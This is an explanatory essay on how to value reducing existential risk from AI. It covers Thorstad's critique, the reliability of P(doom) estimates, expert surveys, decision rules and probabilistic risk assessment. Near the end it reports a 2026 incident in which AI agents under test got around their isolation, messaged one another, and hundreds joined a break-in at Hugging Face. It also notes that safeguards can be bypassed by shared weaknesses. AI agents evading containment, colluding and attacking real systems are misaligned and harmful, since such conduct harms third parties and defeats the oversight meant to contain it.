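Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity would last for a billion years if it avoided the catastrophe. The Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that people who think existential risk is high today have little reason to expect humanity to survive that long, unless they also think the risk will soon fall.

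His basic model, which he takes from Ord, assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. At a risk of 20% per century, that is worth five centuries. Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of survival rises by f × r, so the gain is

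(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk r gains the same amount whatever r is, because r cancels out. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, where v is the value of one century. Halving a 2% risk adds only 1 percentage point, but that future is worth 50v, so the gain is 0.5v in both cases. Even removing this century's risk completely gains no more than v.

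A tenth of a century of everyone's life is still worth a lot by ordinary standards, but this changes Bostrom's calculation enormously. If each century has a billion lives and a 20% risk, the expected loss from a catastrophe this century is 5 billion lives instead of 10¹⁶. Cutting the risk by 1 in 100 million would then save 50 lives on average, not 100 million. With 8 billion lives per century, it would save 400.

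More generous assumptions about the value of future centuries add less than one might expect when the risk is high. If each century's value grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth gains 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If value grows with the square of the number, the gain is 4.5v. With squared growth and a risk of 0.2% per century, the same 10% cut gains about 50,000v, so reducing risk has huge value mainly for people who think the risk is low. Thorstad also considers an action that reduces the risk by 10% in every century. At a starting risk of 20%, and with every century equally valuable, this gains about 0.56v.

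Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that, after correcting three common mistakes, the value of reducing existential risk is far below the leading estimates, perhaps low enough to threaten the moral case for reducing the risk.

### The time of perils

The large numbers come back if the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent technology powerful enough to destroy them, and that those which learn to control it become much safer. Thorstad calculates what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and much lower afterwards:

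| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

The dangerous period has to be short because humanity must survive all of it to reach the safe future. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with a person who faces the same daily risk for a whole year. The first person should do a lot to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time they have left.

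The later risk also has to be extremely low. With a billion lives per century and a dangerous period of two centuries, Bostrom's risk cut of 1 in 100 million saves about 80,000 lives if the risk then falls to 1 in 10,000 per century. For the same cut to save about 80 million lives, close to Bostrom's original figure, the later risk would have to fall to 1 in 10 million per century. Ord puts the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so humanity would need to control its own technology and also reduce the natural risk about a thousandfold.

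Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds them all too weak. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. But India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so if either began to act for all of humanity, it would be protecting less than seven times as many people as before. Thorstad thinks that increase is far too small to explain the fall in risk that is needed.

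Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument, like Jones's models, starts from the idea that richer people put more weight on survival. In his model, people therefore spend a growing share of their income on safety as they get richer, which can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the cause of the danger, which makes sense for climate change but not for AI or engineered diseases, where the cause is new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it.

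Others hope that settling several planets will make humanity safer. That would protect us from an asteroid, but natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's total of one in six. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine able to take over the Earth.

He leaves aside the argument that matters most for AI, that AI itself might end the time of perils. Bostrom has suggested that it could put civilisation under the control of a single body capable of managing all other existential risks. If so, the arrival of advanced AI might be one great danger followed by a much safer period, and reducing that danger would be extremely valuable. But the same concentration of power could produce a permanent tyranny. And if people keep building new AI systems that each carry a risk, there may be no safe period.

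Nobody knows which of these futures is more likely. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from that uncertainty and quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to 1 in 10 million after two centuries. Bostrom's cut of 1 in 100 million then saves about 800,000 lives on average, nearly all of them from the 1% chance that the risk falls. A 1% chance is too large to make this a Pascal's mugging, but if a sceptic thinks such a safe future has only a one-in-a-trillion chance, the answer again depends on tiny probabilities.

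### Which conclusions need future generations

Jones, Shulman and Thornley all argue that people can support much higher spending on AI safety without counting anyone not yet born. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today. Counting future generations changes how much a given reduction in risk is worth. Cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million saves 80 of today's 8 billion people on average. At $10 million per life, that would justify spending up to $800 million. If the cut saves an average of 100 million lives once future people are counted, the same arithmetic would justify $1 quadrillion, several times the value of everything the world produces in a year.

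Counting future generations can also change which disaster a government should work on first. For example, one programme might remove a 0.1% chance of extinction, and another a 0.2% chance of a pandemic that kills 5 billion people but leaves a world that recovers. If only people alive today count, the pandemic programme is better, because it saves 10 million lives on average and the other saves 8 million. But extinction would also prevent all later lives. Even if every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity could expect about four more centuries after this one. With 8 billion lives in each century, including this one, the extinction programme saves 40 million lives on average. It therefore ranks first even without assuming 10¹⁶ future lives or a time of perils.

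The decision to develop AI at all may change in a similar way. In the earlier example, an AI that halved death rates but had a 25% chance of killing everyone gave people alive today an average of 25 more years of life, or 200 billion years in total for 8 billion people. A 25% chance of losing four more centuries with 8 billion people alive is an expected loss of 800 billion years of life. On these numbers, a society that cares only about its present members would use the AI, but one that gives equal weight to later generations would not.

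The claim that reducing existential risk should come before everything else, however small the reduction and whatever the cost, needs much stronger assumptions. Later lives must count in full, humanity must have a real chance of lasting for millions of centuries, and people must be willing to act on very small chances of making a difference. Tarsney (2023) compares efforts to improve the far future with efforts to help people sooner, allowing for the difficulty of predicting distant effects. The case for focusing on the far future looks robust if people simply maximise expected value and don't mind relying on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. If they do mind, his results are mixed.

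## The case that no usable probability exists

Jones's model starts from a 1% risk of extinction from AI, and Thorstad worked with a 20% risk per century from all causes. Neither figure comes from counting past events or from a tested theory. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no estimate of existential risk from AI is good enough for governments to act on. They don't object to forecasting in general, or to companies using such estimates privately. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting open releases of AI models, must justify this to them with more than an intuition expressed as a percentage.

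### No precedent and no theory

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. The choice of class matters fairly little here, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a different data set might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to estimate. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, so anyone estimating the odds that Greece would leave had to choose a reference class from failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced changes of currency.

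People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence of how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that no event has a single correct reference class, but they think a suitable one is much harder to find for AI extinction than even for political events.

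A good theory can make up for missing precedents. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to help work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI development has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI would need about as much computing as the brain, but that assumption is much shakier than the basis for the asteroid estimates, and it doesn't address loss of control.

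The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. People who can't show how they reached a number can still ask to be trusted because their earlier forecasts were accurate, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can tell from a track record who is right about very rare events.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

They support this with an example about two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, except that it never gives a number below 1%. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so G is wrong on only one question in a hundred.

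Under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.5%, and F gives it 0.5% while G gives it 1%. If it doesn't happen, F scores −0.005 and G scores −0.010. If it does happen, F scores −5.3 and G scores −4.6, so the less accurate forecaster gets the better score. F's average advantage is tiny, and chance variation in scores on other questions hides it. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F and G would each need to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better score. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, they would need about a trillion.

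The calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, chance would affect both scores equally wherever their answers agreed, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events rarer than 1%, so a test made up entirely of rare events could be much shorter. Larger errors would take even fewer questions to detect. If somebody gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If the true chance were 1%, the probability that none would happen would be only 5%.

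So exaggerated tail risks can be detected in principle. But nobody has 300 events resembling an AI takeover on which to test a forecaster, which is again the problem of the missing reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that skill at predicting elections wouldn't make us believe someone who announced that aliens were about to land.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters tend to overestimate the risk. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so an unsure forecaster is safer giving a high number. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive. They leave these reasons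 aside because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

### The estimates

In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) describes P(doom), a nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe, as suddenly mainstream. People who state a P(doom) are often answering different questions from one another.

The most elaborate exercise was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with training and a strong record in forecasting) spent months trying to change one another's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider it the best study of its kind, report that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

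A later study by the same institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The institute also asked its continuing panel of experts about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the question, and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the panel's answers.

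The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that questions people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question and results from the 2023 survey. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports on the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

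| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI (no deadline) | 5% (median) |
| 2024 (published) | 22 people who disagreed about AI | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% (concerned group), 0.12% (sceptics) |
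| December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | Same question as in 2023 | 10% (median) |
| 2026 (reported) | Expert panel | AI directly kills over 10% of the world's population | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |

The median researcher's estimate doubled between 2023 and December 2024, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so a modest change of opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Researchers also disagree widely. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers in the later survey gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more.

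About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to its 2024 survey replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences that supplied the names. The wording of a question seems to affect estimates of risk less than estimates of timing. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts reports that four versions of the risk question in 2023 produced medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave the automation of every occupation the same chance by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes a gap of more than 69 years between the answers to similar questions in an earlier survey.

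The estimate depends heavily on who answers. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event started, and their average was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried than most people.

The definition of catastrophe matters just as much. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 out of 24 types of AI risk to each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Those estimates are far higher than the 0.3% in the table, but a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can do damage on that scale. The estimates therefore concern tail risks from which the world would usually recover.

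Individual researchers have named much higher figures. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

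### How the forecasters did on AI progress

By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's review, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned AI progress, and both groups had expected much less of it:

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
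| Score on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The AI experts' 3% does not clearly deserve more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts on their own subjects were about equally accurate. This also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses these estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than those who did badly. And people can underestimate how fast AI will improve without underestimating how dangerous it will be, since they may expect powerful systems to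 be safe.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. It will test forecasts over eight years instead of two or three, but it still won't test forecasts of extinction.

### Acting without a number

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to state a probability still use one. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the risk of a $10 trillion loss. Judged by expected loss, the measure is worth buying if the risk is above 0.02%. A government that agrees the measure would work, but rejects it as too expensive, is acting as if the risk were below 0.02%. This is a good reply to somebody who weighs costs against benefits without admitting to a probability, but it has less force against somebody who rejects expected-loss reasoning itself.

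Forecasters also argue that numbers make disagreements testable. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worrier puts it at 10%, and both believe that a major AI-enabled attack on a power grid would come before any such catastrophe. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and the worrier gives it 80%. If the attack happens, the sceptic's estimate should rise a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000, and the worrier's should rise only to 12.5%. If they had only called the risk "negligible" and "serious", both could claim after the attack that they had been right.

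Numerical estimates can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve the term for probabilities about a thousand times lower.

Lack of evidence doesn't favour inaction either. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" existential risk. One reader commented that they can't be confident of that if forecasts are as unreliable as they say. Their appeal to the burden of proof has a similar weakness, because developing AI imposes a risk on people who may reasonably think the danger is real, just as restrictions burden people who may reasonably think it is imaginary.

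Another reader noted that a single P(doom) estimate doesn't show how much a measure would change the risk, which a government needs to know when setting policy. A forecaster might think the risk is 9% without regulation and 1% with it, and that regulation has a 50% chance of happening. Their P(doom) would be 5%, which is wrong for either option the government is considering. An official who took a low estimate as proof that regulation was unnecessary might be relying on a forecaster whose estimate was low because they expected regulation.

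Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction, they call current estimates "no more rigorous" than those of 2024. They welcome other kinds of AI forecasting, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They don't expect people worried about AI to stop quoting probabilities, but they want policymakers to understand that no validated method produced them.

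### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) agrees that a single probability poorly describes what experts know, but thinks other numbers could do better. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which represents randomness and ignorance separately.

His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are unknown. You can say three different things about the chance of rolling a star:

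- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for a star. You know of one star among six sides, so it is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is whatever the evidence against a star leaves open. Only two sides are definitely blank, so it is 4/6.
- **Probability**, if you assume the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, is 1/3.

Lohn records such a state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third. To get a probability, he divides the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves out the ignorance.

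An expert who gives a 25% chance of AI catastrophe could mean very different things. Lohn's two main readings are [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996].

Under [0.25, 0.75, 0], the expert claims to understand the situation completely, so the only remaining uncertainty is chance. Belief, plausibility and probability are all 25%. A decision-maker could treat AI like a game with known odds and ask whether its benefits justify a one-in-four chance of disaster, or what it would cost to improve the odds. More research into the size of the risk would be a waste of money.

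Under [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the expert has almost no evidence that a catastrophe will happen (belief 0.1%) or that it won't (0.3%, which leaves plausibility at 99.7%). The 25% is fragile. If new research turned just one percentage point of the ignorance into evidence, the probability would fall to 7% if that evidence pointed to safety and rise to 79% if it pointed to danger. A decision-maker would therefore have good reason to pay for research and to prefer precautions that are easy to tighten or relax later. Waiting for the research to finish would be reasonable only if the catastrophe couldn't happen before then.

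Lohn also applies the method to the 22-person study, for which he gives estimates of 25% from the concerned group and 0.1% from the sceptics. If the concerned group held [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics held [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], both would have the same belief in catastrophe, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They would disagree only about the evidence for safety and how much remains unknown. Lohn doubts that this happened, although nobody had asked the questions that would settle it. He thinks each side probably had its own evidence, since the concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

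One problem with the method is that its answer depends on how the analyst treats the ignorance. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into a probability of about 50% instead of 25%. Plausibility is also close to 100% for any danger that nobody has studied, which makes it a bad way to rank dangers. Lohn admits that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable", and that they have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability. He proposes that policymakers keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for it and against it.

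### What happens when analysts combine estimates

Combining several people's estimates can make forecasts more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast on the resolved questions was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But when estimates differ widely, the choice of how to combine them can change the result more than adding another expert would.

Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, published three members' estimates of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for an accidental biological or chemical catastrophe. The ordinary average is 4.3%, but Samotsvety used the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three numbers' product, and got 2.6%. The gap between the two methods grows as the estimates move further apart. For the 20% and 0.12% in the 22-person study, the ordinary average is about 10% and the geometric mean about 1.5%. If one of the two groups is right and nobody can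 tell which, the ordinary average is the correct probability for an expected-loss calculation. The geometric mean gives more influence to very low estimates.

Lohn shows how much depends on assumptions with two imaginary experts who give 15% and 20%:

| What the analyst assumes | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of each estimate (85% and 80%) is ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe, and the analyst discards the conflict between the experts | 4.2% | 4.2% |
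| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe, and the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance | 3% | 32% |
| Each expert is only 30% reliable, and both have studied the same evidence | 5.2% | 75% |

In the first row, each expert offers some evidence of danger and none of safety, so combining their evidence raises the belief in catastrophe to 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%. In the second row, two independent experts both think a catastrophe unlikely, so combining their views makes it less likely than either thought. The weight for catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and the weight for safety is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so the combined probability of catastrophe is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.68), or 4.2%.

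The first three rows are valid only if the experts are independent, but AI experts mostly read the same arguments and surveys. In an extreme case, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. According to the study, the models probably echo their training data, which include the published surveys. Their agreement therefore adds little to what the surveys showed.

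Uncertainty about each step towards a catastrophe can have a similar effect to disagreement between experts. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, 42 people estimated the chances of six steps that would all have to happen for a catastrophe to occur. Multiplying their average answers gave 18.7%, and their direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%. Yet the essay's best estimate is 1.6%, because that figure is meant to describe a typical possible world rather than the average of all of them.

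In a simpler case, suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each equally likely to have a 1% or a 99% chance of happening. The average risk is 25%, but three times out of four, at least one step has a 1% chance and the overall risk is 1% or less. A government that has to act now and wants to minimise expected loss still needs the 25%, since it doesn't know which case it is in. The lower figure shows how much it could gain by finding out, and the essay recommends putting much more effort into that. The result depends on every step being necessary. If AI could cause a catastrophe by several routes, one unlikely step on one route would offer much less protection.

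### Rules that need no single probability

Some decision rules look only at what each policy would lead to. The losses in this table are invented, and they assume that stopping development would work:

| Policy | Loss if AI is safe | Loss if AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Testing and emergency powers | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Stop development | 30 | 30 | 30 |

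Regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the smallest loss any policy could have had in the same situation. If AI is dangerous, the smallest loss is 30, so taking no precautions has a regret of 100 − 30 = 70. Under the minimax regret rule, the best policy is the one whose largest regret is smallest, which is testing. Under a more cautious rule, minimising the worst loss, the best policy is to stop development, because its worst loss is 30 and testing's is 40.

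Minimax regret has the odd property that adding a policy nobody will adopt can change how the other policies rank. Suppose a fourth policy loses 60 if AI is safe and nothing if it is dangerous. Its largest regret is 60, so it would not be chosen. But it lowers the smallest possible loss in the dangerous case to zero, which raises the largest regret of testing to 40 and leaves that of stopping at 30, so stopping now ranks above testing.

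Minimax regret has a bigger problem when the stakes are existential. If a catastrophe were 100 times worse, with losses of 10,000 without precautions and 4,000 with testing, the rule would recommend stopping development however unlikely the danger was. It would also recommend drastic precautions against an alien invasion with similar losses. Somebody has to decide which dangers are credible enough to include in the table, and that takes at least a rough judgement of probability.

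Analysts can instead look for a robust policy, one that does well across a wide range of probabilities. With the losses in the table, testing has the lowest expected loss if the chance that AI is dangerous is between about 8% and 71%. People who put it at 10% and 50% could agree on testing without settling which figure is right, but somebody who put it at 0.38% would choose no precautions. The range also depends on the size of the losses. With the losses 100 times larger, stopping is best at any probability above about 0.6%. One reader of Hanania's essay argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. With the larger losses, stopping is best at both probabilities, but with the smaller ones, taking no precautions is best at 2% and testing is best at 17%.

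Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a stricter kind of robustness, in which policies are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance even if the existential risk is negligible. Testing fails this standard in the table because it adds a loss of 5 if AI is safe. But if the same measures also prevented a loss of 6 from ordinary cyberattacks, they would be better than no precautions at every probability. The reader who objected that uncertainty cuts both ways also wanted policies to help if the risk is high. Testing does, since it reduces the loss from 100 to 34 if AI is dangerous. But in that case stopping development would still do slightly better, and with existential stakes it would do far better.

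## Whether engineering risk assessment works for advanced AI

Engineers often have to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. When the Reactor Safety Study appeared in 1975, no large commercial reactor in the United States had melted down. The study's analysts estimated the probability of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which break often enough to measure, and from the ways those failures could combine. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment. If it worked for advanced AI, analysts could estimate the probability of a catastrophe from smaller failures and rely less on expert surveys.

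### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a reactor's emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough on its own. The cooling fails only if pump A *and* pump B fail. Pump A fails if its motor breaks *or* its valve jams. Analysts multiply the probabilities of independent failures at each "and", and add the probabilities at each "or" if they are small. If the motor breaks 0.6% of the times it is needed and the valve jams 0.4% of the time, the pump fails about 1 time in 100. If pump B is just as reliable and the pumps fail independently, both fail about 1 time in 10,000.

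An event tree starts from an initial failure and works forwards through what could happen next. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the emergency cooling has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing after a break. If both fail, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the containment building also fails and radioactive material escapes. The yearly chance of an escape by this route is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 100 million.

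Engineers can't measure such a small probability by watching reactors, but they can test pumps. About 300 tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that a pump fails less than 1 time in 100. Engineers would need about 30,000 tests of a pair of pumps to show directly that the two fail together less than 1 time in 10,000. They avoid the extra tests by assuming that the pumps fail independently and multiplying their failure probabilities.

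### Failures that share a cause

Two pumps may fail from the same cause, such as a shared manufacturing defect or bad servicing by the same technician. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Suppose each pump still fails 1 time in 100, but a tenth of those failures have a cause that disables both. The chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. Each pump also has a 0.009 chance of failing for its own reasons, so the chance that both do is 0.009², or 0.000081. The chance that both pumps fail is the sum, 0.001081, or about 1 in 925.

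Adding more pumps then hardly helps, if the shared cause disables all of them:

| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Reactors have now run long enough to allow a rough check of the method. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have since run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five cores. The study covered only US designs, but on this comparison its estimate was too low by a factor of about five, which is reasonably good for an event with almost no precedent. Three of the five cores were at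 Fukushima, where a single tsunami knocked out nearly all of the emergency generators.

Safeguards for AI can also fail from a shared cause. A developer might train one model to refuse dangerous requests and a second to screen its answers. If both learned from similar data, the same cleverly worded request might get past both.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that this is a practical problem. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the following month that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

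If each agent had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of joining, the chance that even ten would join was less than one in a million. The large number that joined doesn't prove that the agents influenced one another, because each might have been likely to attack on its own. But they were working on similar tasks and could pass messages, so they had plenty of opportunity to go wrong together. The safeguards also failed together, since the agents got around their isolation from one another and reached a real company's systems in the same episode. One incident isn't enough to estimate what share of AI failures have a common cause, but assuming the share is zero would ignore the best evidence available.

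### Adapting the method to AI

Developers can't take a neural network apart and measure a separate failure rate for each piece, as engineers do with a cooling system. An AI system can also cause harm when nothing in it has broken, for example by giving a criminal excellent advice. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, therefore replace the list of parts with a list of the system's characteristics. An assessment has five main steps:

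1. The assessors describe the system, its uses and its safeguards, and choose the period and level of detail.
2. They go through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its means of acting on the world (such as internet access) and the parts of society it could affect.
3. For each item, they imagine it at the highest level that is plausible for this system and write scenarios that lead from there to a harm. They also start from possible harms and work backwards.
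4. They rate the harm in each scenario on a six-level scale and its likelihood on a nine-level scale. The likelihood scale runs from odds of 1 in 10 or better to odds longer than 1 in a trillion.
5. A spreadsheet converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9 and produces a report card.

To rate likelihood, the assessors break each scenario into steps. They might multiply the chance that the system has a dangerous capability, the chance that somebody misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. They can estimate each step from test results, expert judgement or theoretical arguments. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that would be partial evidence about one step in a misuse scenario.

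Breaking a scenario into steps makes the reasoning easier to check, but the uncertainties multiply along with the probabilities. If assessors can only put the probability of each of three steps between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the probability of the whole scenario could be anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this imprecision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

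The report card shows the highest risk level found for each group of characteristics, so that milder scenarios don't dilute the worst one. This can understate the total risk when there are many bad scenarios. Ten independent routes to the same disaster, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, add up to about 1 in 100, but the highest single rating would still reflect 1 in 1,000. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

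When the paper came out, the spreadsheet was an early version in initial user testing. Specialists from other high-risk industries had reviewed the method. They liked how it breaks down complex scenarios, but suggested that assessors do calibration exercises first. Their comments are little evidence of whether the resulting probabilities are accurate.

### Estimating the damage from cyberattacks

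Touzet and colleagues argue that risk modelling needs both scenarios and numerical estimates. A high score on a hacking test shows that an AI system is capable, but not who would use it, against whom or with what result. A scenario without estimates doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend on prevention.

Some of the same researchers have turned this idea into a procedure and applied it to cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop of 22 specialists, describes it. Analysts choose scenarios that represent different attackers, targets and methods. From past data, they estimate how often each attack begins, how likely it is to succeed and how much damage it does. They then ask experts how an AI system with a given test score would change each number. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce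 a range for the yearly damage.

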